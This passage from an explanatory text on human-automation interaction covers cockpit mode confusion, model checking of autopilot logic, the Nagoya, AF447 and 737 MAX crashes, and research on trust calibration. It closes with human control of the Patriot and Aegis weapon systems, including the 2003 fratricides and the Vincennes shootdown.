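They then tested 20 pilots in a 737-300 trainer. Fourteen had flown aircraft with this kind of automation for an average of about 1,000 hours, and six were finishing their training on it. Each flew a simulated hour from Los Angeles to San Francisco, while an instructor acted as the second pilot and the air traffic controller. Fewer than six had difficulty with any of the routine tasks, such as changing the route. They did much worse on questions and events that required them to predict what the system would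 do:

| Task | Result among the 20 pilots |
|---|---|
| Explain how to abandon a take-off at 40 knots | 16 did not mention disconnecting the automatic throttle |
| Predict two mode displays during the take-off run | 5 named both, 12 named one and 3 named neither |
| Give the height at which the mode for abandoning a landing becomes available | 5 knew it |
| Explain how to leave the automatic approach mode late in the approach | 3 knew all three ways and 7 knew none |

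The first result matters because, below 64 knots, the automatic throttle is still bringing the engines to take-off power. If a pilot pulls the levers back without disconnecting the throttle, it moves them forward again. Some pilots said afterwards that they would have held the levers back. That would work, but Sarter and Woods doubted that pilots would think to do it if they did not expect the levers to move.

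During the final descent, the experimenters also cut off the simulated radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, even though they were looking at the right display. The failure made some symbols disappear, and a missing symbol is harder to notice than a new warning.

Experienced pilots made fewer simple slips. Five of the six trainees entered a new target but forgot to switch on the mode that would use it, nine times in all. Only two of the fourteen experienced pilots did this, once each. But the two groups differed greatly on only three tasks, so the experienced pilots still had most of the same gaps in understanding. Sarter and Woods had chosen situations likely to expose those gaps, and much of the test consisted of questions. The counts therefore measure what pilots knew and are not error rates for ordinary flights.

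### The autopilot that flew through its altitude

Everett Palmer, a NASA researcher, recorded an automation surprise in which a pilot's input and the autopilot's mode change were a tenth of a second apart. It was one of five altitude deviations in a study of 22 airline crews flying two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) describes the incident step by step.

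The autopilot had modes for climbing at a chosen rate, climbing at whatever rate kept a chosen airspeed, and holding its altitude. Separately, the pilot could arm an "altitude capture", which set the altitude where the autopilot would stop climbing. The autopilot switched itself to a fourth mode close to that altitude and levelled the aircraft off smoothly.

1. Air traffic control cleared the crew to climb from 2,100 to 5,000 feet. The captain set 5,000 feet, which armed the capture, and chose a climb of about 2,000 feet per minute.
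2. At 4,000 feet, the captain switched to the airspeed mode. The capture was still armed.
3. Three seconds later, the autopilot began to level off. This disarmed the capture, and the letters "ALT" disappeared from a small window.
4. A tenth of a second after that, the captain turned the vertical-speed wheel to about 4,000 feet per minute. The autopilot stopped levelling off and climbed at the new rate, with no altitude to stop at.
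5. As the aircraft passed 5,000 feet, the captain said, "Oops, it didn't arm," and pressed the altitude-hold button. The aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet.

The captain's explanation was wrong, because the capture had armed and then disarmed itself. Nobody could have reacted to the change in a tenth of a second, but at 4,000 feet per minute the remaining climb to 5,000 feet took about 13 seconds, during which the crew could have noticed the blank window.

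*An Automated Method To Detect Potential Mode Confusions* (Rushby, Crow and Palmer, 1999) explains the surprise by representing the autopilot and the pilot's understanding of it as two "state machines". A state machine is a list of the conditions a system can be in and the events that move it from one to another. The pilot's model has three states: holding altitude, climbing with a limit and climbing without one. In it, a limit stays in force until the aircraft reaches it or the pilot cancels it. The real system has a fourth state because it divides "climbing with a limit" into two, one in which the capture is armed and one in which the aircraft is levelling off.

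Write A for "the capture is armed", L for "the autopilot is levelling off" and P for "the pilot expects the aircraft to stop at its assigned altitude". The pilot's model matches the machine as long as

P = (A or L)

Both can now go through the same events:

| Event | A | L | P | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The climb begins | No | No | No | Yes |
| The pilot arms the capture | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
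| The aircraft nears 5,000 feet | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The pilot turns the vertical-speed wheel | No | No | Yes | No |

Turning the wheel before the aircraft neared 5,000 feet would have changed the climb rate and left the limit in place. After the automatic change, the same movement removed the limit. The pilot's model is a reasonable simplification that works for almost the whole climb, which is one reason a pilot might never correct it.

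### Searching every sequence

Test pilots can try only a small fraction of the possible sequences of button presses and mode changes, but a program called a model checker can try them all if the description of the system is simple enough. It applies every possible event to the initial state, then to each new state that results, until no new states appear. In each state it checks a rule, such as P = (A or L). If the rule fails, the program prints the events that led to that state.

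Rushby entered descriptions of the autopilot and the pilot's mental model into a checker called Murphi, which found the captain's sequence in 0.24 seconds. Palmer and the software-safety researcher Nancy Leveson had already found the flaw by hand and proposed keeping the capture armed until the aircraft reached its altitude. When Rushby added that repair, Murphi found a mismatch they had not reported. Pressing altitude hold during the climb would cancel the capture, but in the pilot's model it would still be armed.

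Rushby corrected that and found another. If the pilot pressed the capture button a second time to cancel it while the aircraft was levelling off, the aircraft would carry on levelling off. Once the design ignored the button during that phase, the search ended without an error. It had covered seven states and six kinds of event. Excluding the one button press the design now ignored, that made

7 × 6 − 1 = 41

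steps. Checking these by hand would be possible but tedious, and real systems can have millions of states.

Rushby also modelled a forgetful pilot, whose belief about whether the capture was armed could change at any moment. With a light that showed whether it was armed, the repaired design produced no surprises as long as the pilot checked the light before each action. In the model, however, looking and acting happen in a single step. The captain in Palmer's study could have seen from such a light that the capture was armed and still turned the wheel just after it disarmed. In that case, the repair to the autopilot's logic matters more than the light.

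If the search finds no mismatch, that shows only that two simplified descriptions agree. Rushby did not know whether his description matched the real MD-88 autopilot, and he chose a plausible mental model for the pilot instead of eliciting one from pilots. His method does not account for how likely a sequence is, or whether a busy pilot will remember the right model or have attention to spare. It also needs a list of modes, which a machine that learned its behaviour from data may not have. *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* (Gelman, Feigh and Rushby, 2013) combines the search with simulation to draw on the strengths of both.

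### Did automation cause these crashes?

On 26 April 1994, a China Airlines Airbus A300 was approaching Nagoya, Japan, with the first officer flying by hand. According to Japanese investigators, the first officer accidentally triggered the lever for a "go-around", in which the aircraft abandons the landing and climbs. The crew then switched on the autopilot with go-around mode still active. The first officer pushed the control column forward to continue the descent, while the autopilot tilted the horizontal stabilizer, a large surface on the tail, almost as far nose-up as it would go. The crew disconnected the autopilot, but the stabilizer stayed where it was. When engine power rose, the nose pitched up steeply and the aircraft stalled. The crash killed 264 of the 271 people aboard.

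The autopilot helped cause this crash by setting up the extreme tilt while the pilot was trying to descend. In go-around mode, pushing on the column did not disconnect the autopilot. Airbus had already offered airlines a modification that would let a hard push disconnect it, but China Airlines had not yet installed it on this aircraft. The crew could also have prevented the crash by letting the aircraft climb or by disconnecting the autopilot sooner. The wartime manual for the C-1 had warned pilots of a similar danger with trim tabs.

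Automation played a different part in the loss of Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, found that ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected at 35,000 feet, and the limit protection that normally prevents a stall stopped working. The pilot flying raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, slowed and stalled. The speed readings had recovered within about a minute of the autopilot disconnecting, but the aircraft hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the disconnection, killing all 228 people aboard.

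The claim that automation caused the crash is weakest here. The autopilot disconnected because it had lost the data it needed, and other A330 crews had lost their airspeed readings while cruising and flown on safely. But the automation made recovery harder. At very low measured speeds, the computers treated the readings behind the stall warning as invalid, so the warning stopped. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, it started again. The copilots had also had no training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed, which is close to what Bainbridge had predicted.

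The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people. Both involved MCAS, software that moved the stabilizer to make the MAX handle like an older 737. Barshi, Degani and colleagues, in *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, focus on the first crash, Lion Air Flight 610, because the crew did not know that MCAS existed.

As the aircraft took off, before MCAS acted, a faulty sensor set off the captain's stall warning, which shook the control column. Other alerts showed that the instruments on the two sides of the cockpit disagreed. The crew later raised the flaps, a normal step after take-off. This armed MCAS, which then repeatedly pushed the nose down. The captain countered 21 activations with a thumb switch, apparently without telling the first officer. After the captain handed over control, the first officer did not use the switch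 enough, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

Barshi and colleagues show why the crew could not have predicted what the controls would do. If the autopilot wrongly moved the stabilizer nose-down, pulling back on the column operated a switch that stopped the motor. MCAS disabled that switch, so pulling back did not stop the motor. A pilot who did not know which system was moving the stabilizer could not tell whether pulling back would stop it. The behaviour looked non-deterministic to the pilots, although it was entirely predictable to the designers.

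The case against automation is strongest in the MAX crashes. Without MCAS, the faulty sensor would have left the Lion Air crew with a noisy and confusing aircraft that could still fly. The day before, a different crew had flown the same aircraft with a similar fault and, with help from a third pilot in the cockpit, switched off the electric trim and landed safely. The Ethiopian crew had supposedly learned about MCAS and how to disable it, but they still crashed. Keeping the Lion Air crew uninformed was a serious failure, but informing pilots was not enough to make the design safe.

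Woods and Sarter argued in 1998 against blaming such accidents on either "human error" or "over-automation", and preferred to call them breakdowns in coordination between crew and machine. That describes Nagoya well, but it can obscure how much easier it is to change the machine than the crew. Boeing could alter MCAS on every MAX, while airlines had to train thousands of pilots to respond correctly under stress.

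### How common surprises are, and what reduces them

Most automation surprises do no harm. In a survey of 200 Dutch airline pilots published in 2017, Robert de Boer and Karel Hurts estimated that each pilot had about three a year. Fewer than one in ten of the cases they reviewed put the aircraft into an undesired state. The estimate relies on pilots' memories and leaves out mode changes that nobody noticed.

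In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe asked airline pilots to explain five events in which a properly working system did something unexpected. They analysed 178 questionnaires. The table shows how many pilots gave only acceptable explanations.

| What the aircraft did | Pilots who explained it |
|---|---|
| Flew through the radio beam that marks the line of the runway, after a sharp turn | 83% |
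| Kept climbing after the pilot selected a lower altitude | 49% |
| Did not turn when told to just after take-off | 48% |
| Failed to join the approach to a new runway | 29% |
| Missed the required heights on a programmed descent | 21% |

Pilots did best on the first event, probably because a person flying by hand could make the same mistake. The second event closely resembles Palmer's case because the autopilot had already begun to level off when the pilot changed the altitude. In the last two events, the aircraft's computer relied on data and calculations that pilots could not easily see.

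Airlines' usual remedy is training. Mauro and colleagues found no relation between pilots' scores and their flying hours or where they had learned about automation, and conclude that current training does not reliably produce a deep understanding. They want pilots to learn what each mode controls, what data it uses, what its target is, and what it will do when it reaches or misses that target. This sounds more useful than memorising procedures, but they did not test whether it reduces surprises. Training managers also told Woods and Sarter that they did not have enough time to teach new systems.

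Clearer displays can fix the weak feedback only if pilots look at them. Researchers who tracked the eyes of twenty Boeing 747-400 pilots on a simulated flight found that the pilots often missed automatic mode changes and spent far more time looking at basic information such as speed and height. A better display would therefore need to attract attention when a mode changes, without adding to the alarms in an emergency like Lion Air's.

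Designers can also remove modes, or make an action have the same effect in more of them. Airlines do some of this by telling pilots not to use certain features. Murphi's search offers direct, if theoretical, evidence for changing the logic, since it no longer found the captain's trap in the repaired autopilot. Boeing made such a change to MCAS before US regulators let the MAX fly again in 2020. MCAS now compares two sensors, acts only once each time they both indicate that the nose is too high, and cannot move the stabilizer further than a pilot can counter by pulling back on the column. A pilot can therefore keep the nose up without first working out whether MCAS is pushing it down.

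## Trust and the decision to rely on the machine

A pilot may stop using an autopilot after several surprises, even for tasks it does well, or stop checking it if it has never surprised them. To explain these decisions, researchers distinguish trust, which is how the pilot feels about the autopilot, from reliance, which is how the pilot uses it. Both differ from reliability, which is how often the autopilot does the job correctly. A driver can trust a lane-keeping aid and still leave it off for a short trip, and an airline can require pilots to use a system they distrust.

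### Misuse, disuse and abuse

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley named three ways automation is used wrongly. Misuse is relying on it too much. In 1995, for example, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty followed a malfunctioning automatic navigation system for at least a day, until the ship ran aground. Disuse is neglecting automation that would help, as bomber pilots did if they insisted on steering by hand when the autopilot could do it better. Abuse occurs when designers or managers automate a task without enough regard for how people will perform afterwards. Uber's decision to leave a lone operator watching its test car is arguably an example.

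False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and they often arise because designers forget how rare the danger is. Suppose a collision warning sounds in 99% of dangerous situations and in only 1% of harmless ones, and that one situation in 1,000 is dangerous. In 100,000 situations, it gives 99 correct warnings and 999 false ones, so the share of warnings that are correct is

99/(99 + 999) ≈ 9%

A driver who ignores this warning will be right about ten times in eleven. The designer can require stronger evidence before the system gives a warning, but then it will miss more real dangers.

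### What trust is based on

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. An attitude comes from beliefs and leads to an intention, which may not lead to an action. For example, a pilot may intend to switch on the autopilot but be too busy to do it.

Lee and See divide the beliefs behind trust into performance, process and purpose. For a lane-keeping aid, performance is how well it has kept the car in its lane so far. Process is how it works, such as by using a camera to find painted lines. Purpose is what its designers meant it for, such as motorway driving. Trust based on only one of these tends to be fragile. If a driver knows only that the aid has worked for a month, its first failure removes the only reason to trust it. A driver who also knows about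 the camera can blame the failure on worn paint and go on trusting the aid where the lines are clear.

Researchers once expected trust in a machine to develop in a fixed order, as trust between people was thought to do. It would rest first on predictability, then on dependability and finally on faith. In a 1996 experiment by Bonnie Muir and Neville Moray, faith came first. The participants had read a description of the machine's purpose before they had seen much of what it did. Lee, Yamani and colleagues repeated the experiment with undergraduates in *Revisiting human-machine trust* (2021) and found that dependability best predicted overall trust. Trust seems more likely to depend on the information people have at the time than to pass through set stages.

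### The pasteurisation plant

The best-known experiments on trust in automation used a simulated plant for pasteurising orange juice. Lee and Moray, of the University of Illinois, published the first in 1992. Participants ran two pumps and a heater, and could set each to automatic or manual control. According to *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021), participants completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each trial.

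*Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (Dekarske, Kong and Joshi, 2024) describes two faults in which a pump failed to respond accurately. The first affected only trial 26, while the second began around trial 40 and was present in every trial that day. The operators' trust had been rising slowly while the pump worked, and it dropped sharply after each fault. It recovered over several trials after the brief fault, but with the lasting fault it kept falling until the operators understood the problem and learned to work around it.

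Lee and Moray described these changes with an equation, which Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, write as

T(t) = φ₁T(t−1) + A₁P(t) + A₁φ₂P(t−1) + A₂F(t) + A₂φ₃F(t−1) + a(t)

T is trust, P is how efficiently the plant performed, F is whether a fault occurred, and t is the trial number. The A's and φ's are numbers fitted to the data, and a(t) is random variation. In words, trust after each trial depends on trust after the previous trial, and on the plant's performance and any faults in both trials.

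Trust recovers slowly after a fault because part of the loss carries over to the next trial. In a simplified example, an operator's trust is normally 8, each fault removes 2 points, and 60% of any shortfall carries over.

| Trust after | One brief fault | A fault in every trial |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Second trial | 6.8 | 4.8 |
| Third trial | 7.3 | 4.1 |
| Fourth trial | 7.6 | 3.6 |

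If a fault occurs in every trial, trust in the example settles at 3. The real operators did better because they adapted. The full equation can partly account for this, since better output raises P.

Wrong advice lowers people's trust more than right advice raises it, but the equation treats the two effects as equal in size. Yang and colleagues found this difference when they had 75 people identify pictures they had seen before, with advice from a computer that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. Participants rated their trust after each of 40 trials. Wrong advice lowered trust more when the person's final answer was wrong, and right advice raised it more when the person's own first answer had been wrong. Two people who receive equally good advice can therefore end up trusting the computer to different degrees.

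*Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025) deals with the unequal effects by switching between several linear equations. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020) points out another weakness of linear equations, which is that they can predict trust beyond the end of the scale, while people's trust levels off as they gain experience with a machine.

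The instructions in the original experiment may also have made the equation look more accurate than it is. They told participants that they would be assessing the plant's performance, and Dekarske and colleagues suspect that this encouraged participants to make their trust ratings follow that performance.

### Trust compared with self-confidence

Trust alone did not settle whether operators used the automatic controls. They also considered how well they could do the job by hand. They tended to choose automatic control when their trust in it exceeded their confidence in themselves, and manual control when it did not. With T for trust, S for self-confidence and b for a personal preference for manual control, an operator uses the automatic controller when

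T − S > b

Suppose two operators with no such preference both rate their trust at 7. One rates their self-confidence at 5 and uses the automatic pump, while the other rates theirs at 8 and works by hand. If a small fault lowers their trust to 6, neither changes what they do. If a larger one lowers it to 4, the first operator switches to manual.

In *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, Lee (1992) tested a more elaborate version of this rule. Trust, self-confidence and individual preferences together accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in how much operators used the three automatic controllers, a close fit that came partly from allowing for each person's preferences.

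Self-confidence can be misplaced too. Lee and See describe a 1993 experiment in which participants had more confidence in themselves than in automation that copied each participant's behaviour and so performed exactly as well.

Operators who switch to manual control cannot see how the automatic pump would have performed, so they may not find out that it has been repaired. This may be why trust did not fully recover when the automation improved. Lee found that people checked automation more often when they distrusted it, so operators who trust it and stay with automatic control are more likely to miss a fault that would have lowered their trust.

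### When trust is calibrated

Calibrated trust matches how well the machine performs in the situation at hand. There are four possible results each time a person decides whether to rely on a machine:

| | The person relies on it | The person does not rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| The machine is right | The person gets the benefit | The person loses the benefit and may make a mistake (disuse) |
| The machine is wrong | The mistake goes through (misuse) | The person has a chance to prevent the mistake |

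A single result is little evidence of whether a person's trust in a machine matches its reliability. It can be sensible to rely on a machine that is nearly always right, even though it will sometimes be wrong.

Nor is it enough for trust to match the machine's average reliability. Suppose a machine has to choose between two answers 100 times and gets 90 right. Somebody who always accepts its choice also gets 90 right. Somebody who accepts it 90% of the time, at random, will on average get

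100 × (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) = 82

right, which is worse. Somebody who knows that the machine fails only in fog, and can do the job without it then, could get all 100 right. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) describes research that makes the same point about decision aids. People reject good advice or accept bad advice because they do not understand the conditions in which the aid works, rather than because they trust it too much or too little in general.

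People can distrust one part of a machine without distrusting the rest. In the pasteurisation experiments, a fault in one automatic controller did not lower trust in similar controllers that worked independently. This is encouraging for a pilot who directs several uncrewed aircraft, if the fault is limited to one of them, such as a damaged sensor. But if all the aircraft run the same software, a fault in one may be a good reason to distrust the others.

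### Learning from a machine that rarely fails

An operator needs to see failures to learn when a machine fails, and a very reliable machine provides few of them. Suppose a lane-keeping aid has trouble only when low sun shines on a wet road. That happens on one trip in 100, and the aid fails on half of those trips, which makes one failure in every 200 trips. The chance that a driver sees no failure in 100 trips is

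(199/200)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 61%

Most drivers will therefore know nothing about the problem after 100 trips. Those who have seen one failure can't tell whether the sun, the water or that road caused it. An aid that failed on one trip in ten would be much worse, but its driver would have seen about ten failures and might have noticed what they had in common. That knowledge can become obsolete when the manufacturer updates the software.

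Drivers may also miss the failures that do occur. Lee and See review experiments in which people who monitored highly reliable automation while doing other tasks were poor at noticing when it failed. In another experiment, people whose only task was to monitor the automation caught almost every failure. The participants were novices and the failures were unrealistically frequent, but later experiments with experienced pilots and with rare faults had the same result.

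A short spell of manual work can help, as Bainbridge suggested. In one flight simulation, participants who took over engine monitoring for 10 minutes were substantially better afterwards at detecting automation failures. Designers can also deliberately show operators failures. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2026) recommends using test simulators to teach operators a system's expected behaviour and its limits. This training can cover only the limits the designers know about.

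### Trust in flight

Volunteers in laboratory experiments risk nothing if the process they control goes wrong. In *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025) studied trust among people testing a real aircraft. They reviewed about 200 hours of tests, from 2021 to 2023, of a small two-seat aeroplane that could taxi, take off, cruise and land by itself. A safety pilot aboard could disengage the automation, or a pilot on the ground could take control.

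Two test pilots and three engineers watched cockpit video and flight data from their own tests, then estimated, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much they had trusted the system at each moment. They also estimated a threshold, the least trust they would have needed to let the system continue. In this account, the pilot takes over when trust falls below the threshold.

The threshold varied widely during a flight. It was very low while taxiing, although pilots sometimes took over anyway because the system drove more gently than they liked. It rose during take-off, when the safety pilot's hand hovered over the disengage switch, and was highest during landing. In the cruise, the system always held its path more precisely than the pilot did, and trust slowly grew. But when a test required rocking the aircraft, pilots accepted larger and faster movements if they were flying it themselves, even though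 they knew the automation had finer control.

The threshold is useful because it explains how a pilot can trust a system equally in two phases of flight but rely on it in only one. However, the evidence for it is weak. The five people made their estimates long afterwards, based partly on when they had disengaged the system and where their hands had been, so the estimates can't independently show that trust caused those actions. Another weakness is that most of the researchers worked for Ribbit, the company developing the system.

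In *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, Scielzo and Lin (2025) varied the machine's accuracy. In an F-16 simulator, 14 military pilots and 14 people with almost no flying experience each flew four missions, directing four uncrewed aircraft from a tablet. They had to attack enemy air defences and ignore decoys. The tablet displayed a confidence score from 0 to 100% for each of five possible targets per mission, and participants were supposed to treat a target as real if its score was above 80%. The scores were sometimes accurate and sometimes misleading. After each decision, participants received a report on whether they had been correct.

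Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 during the missions. Trust averaged 3.82 in missions where the scores were accurate throughout or at first, and 2.37 in missions where they were misleading throughout or at first. Participants also identified targets more accurately in the first group of missions.

Scielzo and Lin conclude that first impressions fixed people's trust for the rest of a mission, and that a new mission reset it. The overall effect of accuracy is large and convincing, but the finding about first impressions is less secure because the article's text and its table of the design give different orders of good and bad scores for two of the four missions. The immediate reports also made it unusually easy to learn whether to trust the scores, whereas a pilot in combat might never find out that a destroyed target was a decoy.

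Where operators look can show how closely they are checking a machine. In *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, Smith and Schnell (2026) tracked pilots' gaze during live combat manoeuvres in a real aircraft. Simulated automation appeared to fly the aircraft while the pilots worked on other combat tasks. On some runs, the pilots also had an aid designed to help them divide their attention between those tasks and monitoring the automation. With the aid, they performed better, reported more trust and had a lower mental workload. The better performance is good evidence that the aid helps, but the increase in trust is harder to judge, because more trust is an improvement only if the automation is reliable enough to justify it.

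### When people say one thing and do another

Questionnaires are the easiest way to measure trust, but what people report often differs from what they do. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues find that trust ratings and reliance usually rise together, but how closely varies widely. In the F-16 simulator, the ratings participants gave during a mission had no significant relationship with how often they followed the recommendations. Scores on a longer questionnaire after the mission were significantly correlated with reliance (r = 0.48), but accounted for only about 23% of the variation in it. Those scores may also have partly reflected how well the mission had gone.

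People's stated attitudes to automation sometimes contradict their behaviour. Lee and See describe research in which people said they preferred automated aids to human ones, yet were more likely to disregard the automated aids. In another experiment, a questionnaire measured people's general tendency towards complacency about automation. Those who scored high detected 53.4% of the automation's failures, compared with 18.7% for those who scored low.

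People's use of automation is an imperfect measure of their trust in it. A pilot may switch off a trusted autopilot to practise flying by hand, or leave a distrusted one on because there is too much else to do. A pilot may also leave the autopilot on but keep a hand over the disengage switch. A record of switch positions would count that pilot as relying fully on the automation, even though the pilot was ready to take over at any moment.

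### Explanations and confidence displays

If people misjudge a machine because they can't tell when it is likely to fail, the machine could display its confidence or explain its reasoning. This improves calibration only if people rely on the machine more when it is right and less when it is wrong. Suppose a new display raises the share of correct recommendations that people accept from 80% to 90%, and the share of wrong ones from 60% to 85%. People now trust the machine more, but they are worse at telling good advice from bad.

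In some early experiments, people used displays and decision aids better when they had information about reliability. When pilots knew that a display predicting other aircraft's movements was not completely reliable, they divided their attention more sensibly between it and the raw data. In another experiment, a display used brightness to show how reliable each source of information was, and people gave more weight to the better sources. Teaching air traffic controllers in which situations a decision aid was less reliable also made their trust in it more appropriate.

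Other displays raised trust without giving people a better reason for it. Lee and See report that more realistic images made people rely more on a system that pointed out targets, and that detailed pictures made pilots more likely to follow an aid's advice blindly. Dekarske and colleagues had 80 people search a grid alongside a computer-controlled searcher. People trusted it more when it found more, but also when its path was easier to understand. A clear explanation could also make a machine seem more capable than it is.

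A confidence score also has to be accurate, meaning that about 80% of the targets scored at 80% turn out to be real. The misleading scores in the F-16 simulator gave people false grounds for confidence, though they could check the readings from each aircraft's sensors. Because every mission had a confidence score, the experiment can't show whether people would have done better without one.

In interviews for *The Complex Relationship of AI Ethics and Trust in Human–AI Teaming*, 14 US Air Force pilots said that if a machine teammate behaved unethically, they would want to understand its reasoning before trusting it again, but they worried that they would not be able to follow it. A 2021 article published by the U.S. Naval Institute more modestly proposes telling aviators what conditions may strain an AI's decisions and how it will respond. This is closer to the information that helped in the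 early experiments, although the article does not test the idea.

Lee and See suggest that a simpler machine could sometimes be a better choice than a more capable one. Suppose a complex machine is right 95% of the time and its operator can't tell when it is wrong. A simpler machine is right only 90% of the time, but its operator recognises and corrects eight of every ten mistakes. Together they are right 98% of the time.

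## Who chooses the target and who fires

An operator who can recognise a machine's mistakes still needs time to stop them. The crew of an air-defence battery may have less than a minute, and a mistake can kill civilians or people on the crew's own side. Dividing an attack, which armed forces call an engagement, into six stages helps show what the crew controls.

The US Army's Patriot system fires missiles from the ground at aircraft and ballistic missiles. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. The table follows John Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017), in which he draws on more than 35 years' experience of the system as an engineering psychologist.

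| Stage | What has to happen | Who does it in Patriot |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting | Notice an object and follow its movement | Radar |
| Identifying | Work out what it is and whose it is | Software classifies it, and the crew adds outside information |
| Selecting | Pick it as a target under the rules on when to shoot | Software and crew |
| Authorising | Permit the weapon to fire | The operator in semi-automatic mode, but nobody has to in automatic mode |
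| Firing | Launch the missile and guide it | The system |
| Aborting | Stop the attack | The operator, even while the missile is in flight |

### Approval, veto and preset limits

A person can control the authorising stage by approving each shot, by having time to veto it, or by setting limits beforehand within which the weapon attacks by itself. These limits can include a type of target, an area and a period. Approval and veto are levels 5 and 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, and the operator may see the same screen in both. When the operator can't keep up, threats get past a system that needs approval, whereas a system that fires unless vetoed carries out mistaken attacks that the operator didn't stop in time.

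Suppose a radar detects a missile at a distance D of 30 km, approaching at a speed v of 0.6 km per second. The interceptor flies at u = 1 km per second and has to hit the missile at least d = 5 km away. If the software needs c = 10 seconds to classify the missile, the time left for a person is

(D − d)/v − d/u − c = 25/0.6 − 5/1 − 10 ≈ 27 seconds

If ten missiles arrive together and the operator has 27 seconds to respond, approving every shot leaves an average of 2.7 seconds for each. If the system fires unless the operator vetoes a shot, the operator can spend the same 27 seconds on the one track (an object the radar is following) that looks wrong. Hawley, who otherwise criticizes Patriot's automatic mode, accepts that crews need something like it against a large missile attack.

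With preset limits, people make the decision before the launch, when they have more time but less information. Someone who sends a weapon to attack tanks in a 10 km square for two hours has to know what its sensors could mistake for a tank and what might enter the square in that time. *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (Anews, 2026) explains that the operator of such a weapon may not know exactly what, when or where it will strike.

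| Arrangement | What the person needs to know | Time needed | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each shot | Enough about this target to justify attacking it | Enough to check every target | The weapon holds its fire |
| Veto | Enough to recognise a mistake | Enough to notice it and stop the attack | The weapon fires |
| Preset limits | What the weapon could confuse with a target, and what may enter the area | Ample before launch, perhaps none afterwards | The weapon attacks whatever fits the limits |

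### Patriot and the friendly aircraft

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. Britain's Ministry of Defence found that the software's criteria for such missiles were much broader than the threat from Iraq required. The Tornado's identification signal, which should have marked it as friendly, was not working. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and their training had concentrated on recognising generic threats rather than false alarms. Some of their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they knew less than usual about nearby air traffic.

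Commanders then wanted another check before Patriot fired. According to Hawley, they put the launchers on standby but left the batteries in automatic mode. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The officer directing the batteries ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, a launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F-18 instead of a missile, and the pilot was killed.

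This was a mode error like those in airliner cockpits. The commanders had added a human step to prevent a mistake, but the officer who carried out that step did not know or had forgotten that it would authorise a shot.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer for failing to abort the engagement after launch. Hawley considers this hindsight, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Army had become overconfident in Patriot, reduced its crews' experience and training, and encouraged them to trust the system without question. Hawley had warned of such problems in an unpublished paper in 1992, so he has a stake in this explanation. But the board also criticised the training for favouring "rote drills" over critical thinking, which supports him.

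The Army later added incidents like those of 2003 to its training, taught crews to question the system's classifications, and increased oversight of decisions to fire. Hawley wrote in 2017 that crews still did not train much longer than before or stay in the job long enough to become proficient. In tests of new software, similar mistakes still occurred when events did not follow the script.

After the F-18 shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot batteries from firing without its specific permission. This prevented another mistake of the same kind, but there is often too little time to ask permission to intercept a ballistic missile. Hawley judges that the decision effectively took Patriot out of the war, and that it was lucky no more missiles came.

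### The Vincennes and the airliner

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus A300 flying from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship had the Aegis combat system, which links radar, computers and missiles and records its data. The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared those records with the crew's reports.

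| | What crew members reported | What Aegis recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Identity signal | A military code linked to Iranian F-14 fighters | A civilian code |
| Height | Descending towards the ship | Climbing, at about 12,000 feet when the ship fired |
| Speed | Increasing, to about 455 knots | About 380 knots |

The false identity probably came from a device that reads the codes aircraft transmit. An operator had apparently left it set to read signals from around Bandar Abbas airport, which military aircraft also used, so it could have picked up another aircraft's code after the airliner had left.

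The mistake about height is harder to explain. The ship's large displays showed the aircraft's position and heading, but not its height. To tell whether it was climbing, an operator had to compare successive readings on a small screen. Aegis had also changed the airliner's track number, and the old number went to a distant American aircraft that was descending. Later analysts have suggested, as another cause of the mistake, that someone may have looked up the old number and read the wrong aircraft's height.

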